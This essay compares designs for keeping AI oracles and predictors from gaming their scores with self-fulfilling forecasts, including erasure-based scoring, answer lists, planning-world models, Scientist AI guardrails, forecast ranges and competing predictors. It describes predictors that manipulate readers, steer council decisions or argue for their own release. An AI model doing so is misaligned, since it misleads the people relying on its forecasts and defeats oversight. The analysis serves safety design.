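We don't usually respect a decision less because the person had more information. If a woman learns that people like her split almost evenly after a month of thought, she knows her decision is close, and she may take more care over it or stop blaming herself for finding it hard. If the oracle forecasts that she will reject a move she feels sure about, she has a reason to check whether she has overlooked something. On this view, the verdict she reaches after reading a good forecast deserves more weight than the unread baseline, and a service that hides its forecasts from her is withholding evidence.

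The weak point in this argument is that the forecast summarises the conclusions people like her reach from considerations she is about to examine herself, and isn't direct evidence about the job or the city. If she weighs those considerations and then treats the forecast as further evidence, she counts them twice. The forecast adds something only where she would have missed a consideration or made a mistake, and she can't tell where from a bare number.

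A panel's vote is informative partly because its 300 members have thought about the question separately or in small groups. If they have all read a forecast that 60 per cent will vote yes, some may go along with the expected majority, and the vote will reveal less about what each of them thinks.

The experiments offer the opposing view only limited support. In the study of simulated future selves, people tended to move towards whichever option they had heard about, though the design made neither option better. This kind of influence doesn't depend on the information being good. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the changes they observed were improvements, because their participants saw no new facts or arguments. They note that confidence among like-minded people could help a minority keep a sound view, but could also protect a mistaken one from correction.

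People can use an oracle's forecasts to reach a verdict without seeing a forecast of the verdict itself. In Wei Dai's committee entry in *Contest*, the committee asks the oracle what would happen after each of several possible actions. It then asks what the committee would recommend if it knew those predicted consequences. If the draw hides the answer to this question, the members read the earlier answers and decide what to recommend.

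The woman could do the same. She would first ask about rents, the commute and how often people who move this far see their old friends, and read the answers. Then she would ask whether she would approve. If that final forecast is erased, she would reflect with the earlier answers in front of her. Those answers were fixed before the oracle made the final forecast, so the forecast still can't affect her verdict. The oracle would then be predicting a well-informed verdict that she reaches without seeing the forecast. As before, this works only if the oracle seeks reward solely within its current episode.

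### Measure the effect of reading

An advice service can measure how much its forecasts change people's verdicts. It now records verdicts only from clients whose forecasts the draw has hidden. It could also choose some of the other clients at random, after they have read their forecasts, and pay them to complete the same month of reflection. An interviewer would record their verdicts in the same way and on the same day.

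Suppose 200 clients in each group finish, and that the forecasts average 45 per cent in both.

| | Forecast hidden | Forecast read |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 45% | 45% |
| Approved of the move | 47% | 40% |
| Result minus forecast | +2 points | −5 points |

The middle column shows the oracle's own error, two points. The right-hand column shows the error readers experience, five points in the other direction. The seven-point difference between the two groups is the estimated effect of reading.

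Even with 200 people in each group, this estimate is rough. When the rate of yes verdicts is near 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or 5 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of 17 points to a rise of 3. The service would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point effect.

Hidden forecasts are scarce, since at an erasure rate of 5 per cent it takes 4,000 clients to get 200 of them. Verdicts from readers require only the reflection, because readers already have their forecasts. But extra readers can't make up for a shortage of hidden forecasts. With only 50 hidden forecasts, the standard error stays above 7 points however many readers take part.

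The averages can also miss a large effect. If high forecasts raise approval and low ones reduce it, the two effects may cancel out, as opposite shifts nearly did among the young adults with simulated future selves. The service should also check how closely verdicts follow forecasts. If the forecasts are well calibrated for clients who haven't read them, approval in that group rises ten points for each ten-point rise in the forecast. If it rises fifteen points among readers, the forecasts are probably self-fulfilling. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points among forecasts, the standard error of this five-point gap is about 2.3 points, so the service would have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

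The comparison is fair only if both groups finish at similar rates. A client who has read a confident forecast may see little point in another three weeks of thinking. If such people drop out, the remaining readers will be mostly those who doubted the forecast. The service should pay both groups the same and report how many in each never gave a verdict. It could also follow a third group who had never used an oracle, to see whether the existence of a hidden forecast changes what people conclude.

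Readers' verdicts must never affect the oracle's score or which version the service keeps, since using them for either would again favour forecasts that come true because people read them. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection for their own predictor. They choose between versions only by measurements on a fixed dataset, and use later observations only as data for a future training run. An advice service can likewise store its readers' verdicts separately from the labels.

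A council can use a single question to measure how seeing the forecast affects votes, because the officials who read the forecast are not the people who reflect on the question. After reading it, the officials could convene two panels and show it to only one. If 300 people vote in each panel and their votes are independent, the difference between the panels' vote shares has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Discussion within the panels would increase the standard error.

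### What to tell the reader

"You are 45 per cent likely to approve" is a natural way to report the forecast, and it is wrong once she has read it. A more accurate notice, using the figures above, would be:

> We expect about 45 per cent of people in circumstances like yours to approve of this move after thinking about it for a month without seeing a forecast. You have now seen one, so this does not predict what you will decide. In our last check, 40 per cent of clients who read their forecasts approved, compared with 47 per cent of those who did not. That difference may be due to chance. The forecast is based only on what you wrote in the form.

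The notice should also name the reflection procedure and state how the service counts people who never reach a verdict, because both affect the number. The service's accuracy record should come from hidden forecasts, since readers can make a bad forecast look good. Without such a record, people guess how accurate the service is. Participants in one of Naito and Shirado's studies who had no information about the AI's accuracy estimated that it would predict their choice correctly about 62 per cent of the time.

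A notice probably won't remove the influence. In the same study, people who left the dollar behind and people who took both boxes gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, so correcting those estimates might not have changed many choices. Some participants also deliberately did the opposite of what they thought the AI would predict, and a warning could encourage more of that. If the woman is going to spend the month thinking anyway, the service will protect her judgement better by keeping the forecast sealed until she has written down her own verdict.

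## Compare other ways to remove the incentive

Sealing the forecast helps only a client who will finish her month of reflection anyway. A service that answers people on the first day must either hide some answers or find another way to keep its oracle from gaining by influencing them. Several other designs leave all or nearly all answers readable, and the woman with the job offer is a useful test of them. Her chance of approving is 0.45 if she reads nothing and 0.40 if she reads a forecast of 0.45. If she reads a forecast of 0.15 or 0.75, her chance of approving matches the forecast.

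### Limit what the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the low-bandwidth oracle alongside the counterfactual oracle. It can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. One way to draw up the list is to estimate the length of the shortest harmful message, such as an argument for releasing the oracle, and allow only shorter answers. People read every answer, and every answer is scored.

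The list stops the oracle from writing a persuasive message, but it can still give a self-fulfilling answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose result doesn't depend on anyone knowing the answer, or questions that are "top answer preserving". The second condition is

arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′))

Here R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, and ∅ is a blank answer on the list. The left side is the answer that would match events best if the oracle had said nothing, and the right side is the answer that earns the most when people read it. The condition holds if the two answers are the same. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

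Suppose the woman's list contains only "you will approve" and "you will not", and the oracle earns a point for being right. If she reads nothing, she has a 55 per cent chance of rejecting the move. Suppose also that reading "you will not" raises that chance to 85 per cent, and that reading "you will approve" raises her chance of approving to 75 per cent. "You will not" is then the best answer whether or not she reads it, so the condition holds. The condition ensures that the oracle predicts the verdict she was already more likely to reach, but it doesn't limit how much reading the answer raises that likelihood, in this case from 55 to 85 per cent.

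If the two answers instead moved her chance to 0.25 and 0.85, the condition would fail, and the oracle would do best by persuading her to take the job.

Nobody receives a blank reply under this design, but every answer needs a label. A service with 1,000 clients would have to organise 1,000 months of reflection, compared with 50 if it erased 5 per cent of answers. Scoring only a random sample of the answers would reduce this work but leave the incentive in place.

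The design suits the city council better, because officials can read the answer without showing it to the panel. To score an oracle's choice between research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke would fund both its choice and a random project, then judge, even subjectively, how much better the oracle's choice turned out. A council could similarly show the oracle's choice of traffic scheme and a random scheme to separate panels, without telling either panel whether its scheme was the oracle's choice.

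A limit of 5 bits allows 32 different answers, which is enough to give a vote share in steps of five percentage points but not to state the panel's reasons. Splitting a longer answer between two oracles is risky because the combined answer can be harmful even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow it only if people can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle, and a panel's statement of reasons can rarely be split so that the first half can be checked on its own.

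### Hide the answer only inside the model

Holtman keeps the erasure but moves it into the oracle's model of the world. The oracle first learns from real records how people and events behave. It then reasons about an imaginary version of the world, called the planning world, where the people who asked the question always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real one. The woman would read 0.45 if the model is right about her.

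No client loses an answer, and no one has to reflect just to produce a score. The drawback, which Holtman acknowledges, is that blank screens never occur in the real records, so the system has to infer what they would lead to.

Suppose the service's records cover only clients who read forecasts close to 0.45, and 40 per cent of them approved. The forecast may have lowered approval from 45 per cent, raised it from 35 per cent, or had no effect. The records fit all three possibilities equally well, and more records of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Random erasures supply the missing evidence, and Holtman describes them as a special kind of exploration.

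Holtman suggests learning instead from people who received an answer to a different question, one that revealed nothing about this one. A client who asked only about rents in the new city has seen no forecast of her own verdict, so she resembles a client shown a blank screen. But she may be keener on moving than the clients who ask whether they would approve. The service also has no comparable verdict from her unless it pays her to complete the same month of reflection, which would use up some of the saving.

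The imaginary world can have leaks too, since a realistic model of the woman facing a blank screen might include her consulting a second oracle. Designers could in principle blank every oracle's screen in the planning world at once, but the forecast would then describe a world even further from anything in the records.

### Train without feedback from released answers

The Scientist AI proposal changes how the predictor learns. Fornasiere and colleagues want training to have what they call consequence invariance, meaning that it would proceed the same way regardless of which consequences of the predictions anyone preferred. The effects of the system's released answers don't feed back into training, so it never learns that telling the woman 0.15 improves its score.

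Bengio and colleagues give a formal version, based on swapping possible futures that the system's starting assumptions treat as equally likely, such as heads and tails in future coin tosses. An invariant predictor's answers must swap in the same way, so it can't favour either future. In their example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the published forecast affects the direction. A predictor that is invariant under swapping up and down can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged. The woman's approval and rejection aren't interchangeable, because her history makes one more likely than the other, so swapping them gives her no protection.

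The predictor also learns to say what would happen if it gave a particular answer q. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a q that the predictor would still endorse after taking the effect of releasing it into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

Q is the predictor's estimate of the chance of y given x, and "do" marks the answer as set from outside. For the woman, both 0.15 and 0.75 satisfy this condition. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose by explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of a specified harm, but neither answer is obviously harmful here. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the one closest to an even chance, the woman reads 0.75 and will probably take the job. The tie-breaking rule has then settled much of her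 decision, although nobody has manipulated her in secret.

The service could avoid this by asking the predictor what would happen if the scaffold released nothing, which should return 0.45. The design's guardrail already makes a similar comparison. It estimates how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a specified harm, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. A service could use the same comparison to estimate that a forecast of 0.15 or 0.75 would move her by 30 points and a forecast of 0.45 by 5 points. If the training data contain few verdicts from people who read nothing, these estimates have the same weakness as Holtman's planning world.

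#### What the safety bound covers

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit. They prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they sort untrained, randomly initialised predictors into bands with similar training losses. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

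The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. R should be tiny if the harm requires many coordinated errors, because few random predictors would make exactly those errors. C should be modest if nothing in training points towards those errors. The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions, and that a perfectly trained predictor would be safe enough with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues concede that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Adversarial testing could show that R is larger than hoped, but it could not prove that R is small.

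Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users to cause the harm. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The argument applies to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. It offers the woman little reassurance, because one wrong number is enough to mislead her, though it might cover a plan to steer thousands of clients in the same direction.

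#### Moral claims as records

Storing text as records of who said what also determines how the system treats moral claims. The system stores "Torture is wrong" as a record that a particular person said so, which is true or false regardless of one's view of morality. "Red is the best colour" becomes a fact about somebody's preference. Bengio and colleagues say that the system is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth, and they limit their claims about accuracy to statements that are definitely true or false.

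This fits forecasts of reflective endorsement fairly well. The claim "after a month of reflection, she will tell the interviewer that she approves" has a definite truth value, while "the move is right for her" may not. The service still has to specify a reflection procedure, as it would for a counterfactual oracle. Users may be tempted to leave the procedure out and simply ask whether closing the old centre to cars is right. The system could return a probability, because it considers the truth of a claim as one possible explanation for why people make it, but no measurement or panel vote would ever test that probability.

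The design doesn't hide answers to score predictions, though its guardrail withholds some. But a council can't adopt it by adjusting an existing chatbot, because Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor should not start from a pretrained language model. LawZero is building the system, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as still under way.

### Report a range instead of a number

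Heitzig removes the choice between self-fulfilling answers by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the woman's chance of approving after she hears the set C. Heitzig asks for a set that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

A reader may narrow the set to any part C′ and act on that. The equation requires the full set to contain every outcome that could result, and nothing else. Many sets may meet this requirement, so the oracle must report the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, which concerns ordered collections, guarantees that a smallest one exists.

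The set can be built up from the empty set, which counts as one of its parts. If the woman hears nothing, her chance is 0.45, so the set must include 0.45. She might then act on 0.45, which would make her chance 0.40, so the set must include 0.40 too. Continuing this way adds the same values as repeated corrections, falling towards 0.15. If the oracle may report only intervals, its answer is the range from 0.15 to 0.45.

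Heitzig proves that, under three conditions, the interval runs from the no-answer baseline to the self-fulfilling value that repeated announcements would reach. The reader's response must have no sudden jumps, a higher forecast must never lower the result, and hearing a range must never push the reader beyond the responses that its individual values would produce. In the woman's case, hearing "0.15 to 0.45" should leave her chance between 0.15 and 0.40, so the report stays true after she reads it. The only single numbers that would stay true are 0.15 and 0.75.

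The other self-fulfilling value, 0.75, is missing because someone who starts at 0.45 would never reach it. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that includes the baseline and every self-fulfilling value. It would give her a range of 0.15 to 0.75, which is too wide to be much use.

The narrower range contains the unread baseline but doesn't identify it. A woman with a baseline of 0.15 would receive the same range if repeated forecasts would raise her probability to 0.45. If she wants to know where her own thinking leads, the service has to tell her which end is the baseline. It also has to explain that the width measures the possible effect of reading, since most people would take it for ordinary uncertainty.

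Real readers may not meet the conditions either. For people who defy predictions, as some of Naito and Shirado's participants did, a higher forecast can lower the result. In Heitzig's example of a startup founder, the third condition fails because ambiguity unsettles the founder. When the set in that example did not have to be an interval, the smallest one was a continuous range from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus isolated values up to 0.40.

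Everyone still gets an answer under this design, but a less precise one. The design also requires knowing what happens when the oracle declines to answer, because the construction starts from that case. The most direct way to find out is to have the oracle decline at random, which amounts to an erasure. For a panel that never sees the forecast, the range shrinks to a single number and the design adds nothing.

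### Make predictors compete

Another approach has two or more predictors forecast the result of each action that somebody might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the problem with using only one predictor. In its example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without the extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. A predictor that gives one figure for these patients does best by saying exactly 70 per cent, which keeps them from getting the care. Asking for separate figures with and without care doesn't solve this, because the predictor can report 90 per cent without care and an even higher figure with it. The hospital then has no reason to give the extra care, so nobody tests the false figure.

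Hudson proposes giving each predictor its accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. An outcome that is easier to predict raises all their scores equally, so the gain cancels out.

Suppose the council will either close the old centre to cars or make it one-way, and wants the option that a majority of residents is more likely to endorse a year later. The true chances are 50 per cent for closing and 25 per cent for the one-way system. Under a quadratic penalty, a lone predictor's expected penalty is 0.25 if the council closes the centre and 0.1875 if it chooses the one-way system. The predictor therefore gains by claiming that closing has only a 20 per cent chance, so that the council chooses the one-way system. With two predictors, each scored by the other's penalty minus its own, telling the same lie earns both a net score of zero. If one of them instead reports 50 per cent and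 the council goes by the more favourable forecast for each option, the council closes the centre. The honest predictor's expected penalty is then 0.25 and the liar's is 0.34, which gives the honest predictor an expected net score of 0.09.

Hudson proves that in any equilibrium between the predictors, the council chooses the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve this without building in preferences about outcomes. The proof assumes that all the predictors have the same information. If a rival had no information and always predicted 50 per cent, its penalty would be 0.25 whatever the council did, so the informed predictor would again gain by steering the council.

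An earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024), tests the idea on small networks with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to manipulate a simulated decision maker, whose results stopped improving early, but networks trained to compete did not learn to manipulate it. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from one network also removed manipulation that the network had already learned, and did so faster than training in which influence had no effect on the score.

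The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed actions. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose, but the forecast can also influence which dish the professor orders. The woman's case is harder, because the forecast can change what she thinks of the job as well as whether she takes it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes other scores for forecasts tied to actions, but says its assumption of invariance to the forecast may be hard to justify in practice.

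A service could avoid this by treating each possible forecast, and silence, as an action. Two predictors would state her chance of approving after each one. But the rule strictly rewards honesty only about actions the service might take, so the service would sometimes have to stay silent to get an honest figure for silence.

### Which design suits which question

The table compares the designs for a service with 1,000 clients.

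| Design | Answers hidden for scoring | What the woman reads | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread scoring at a 5 per cent erasure rate | About 50 | 0.45, or nothing | Nothing leaks into unread episodes |
| Short answer list | None | "You will not approve" | Reading doesn't change which answer is best |
| Blank screen in the model | None | 0.45, if the model is right | Records of other situations reveal unread verdicts |
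| Training without feedback from released answers | None, though a guardrail blocks some | 0.15 or 0.75, or 0.45 if the service asks about silence | Training doesn't favour dangerous predictors |
| Range | None | 0.15 to 0.45 | Her response rises smoothly with the forecast |
| Competing predictors | None | A forecast for each choice | Predictors share the same information, and forecasts act only through the choice |

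A short list is enough when officials need only a ranking and can keep it from the panel. Competing predictors suit a council that must choose between policies and will learn later what residents think of the one it chose. A range is the most honest forecast to publish when its readers will decide the outcome and want to know what will happen after they have read it. Training without feedback from released answers makes most sense for a developer building a predictor for many uses, since no council could afford to build one just for traffic schemes.

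The blank screen in the model is the natural choice when real erasures take too many resources, as they can when each label requires a whole panel. Of the options in the table, only this one and asking a Scientist AI about silence would give the woman an unread forecast of her one important decision without a risk of getting nothing.

Unread scoring remains the best choice when a service has many similar clients, can have some of them reflect without seeing a forecast, and has no other reliable evidence of what people conclude without one. An advice service that handles thousands of job offers meets all three conditions. After the first 50 labels, it could also compare a blank-screen model's predictions with the verdicts of clients who read nothing, then lower the erasure rate if the two agree. It should not lower the rate to zero, because a model that was right about this year's clients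 may be wrong about next year's.
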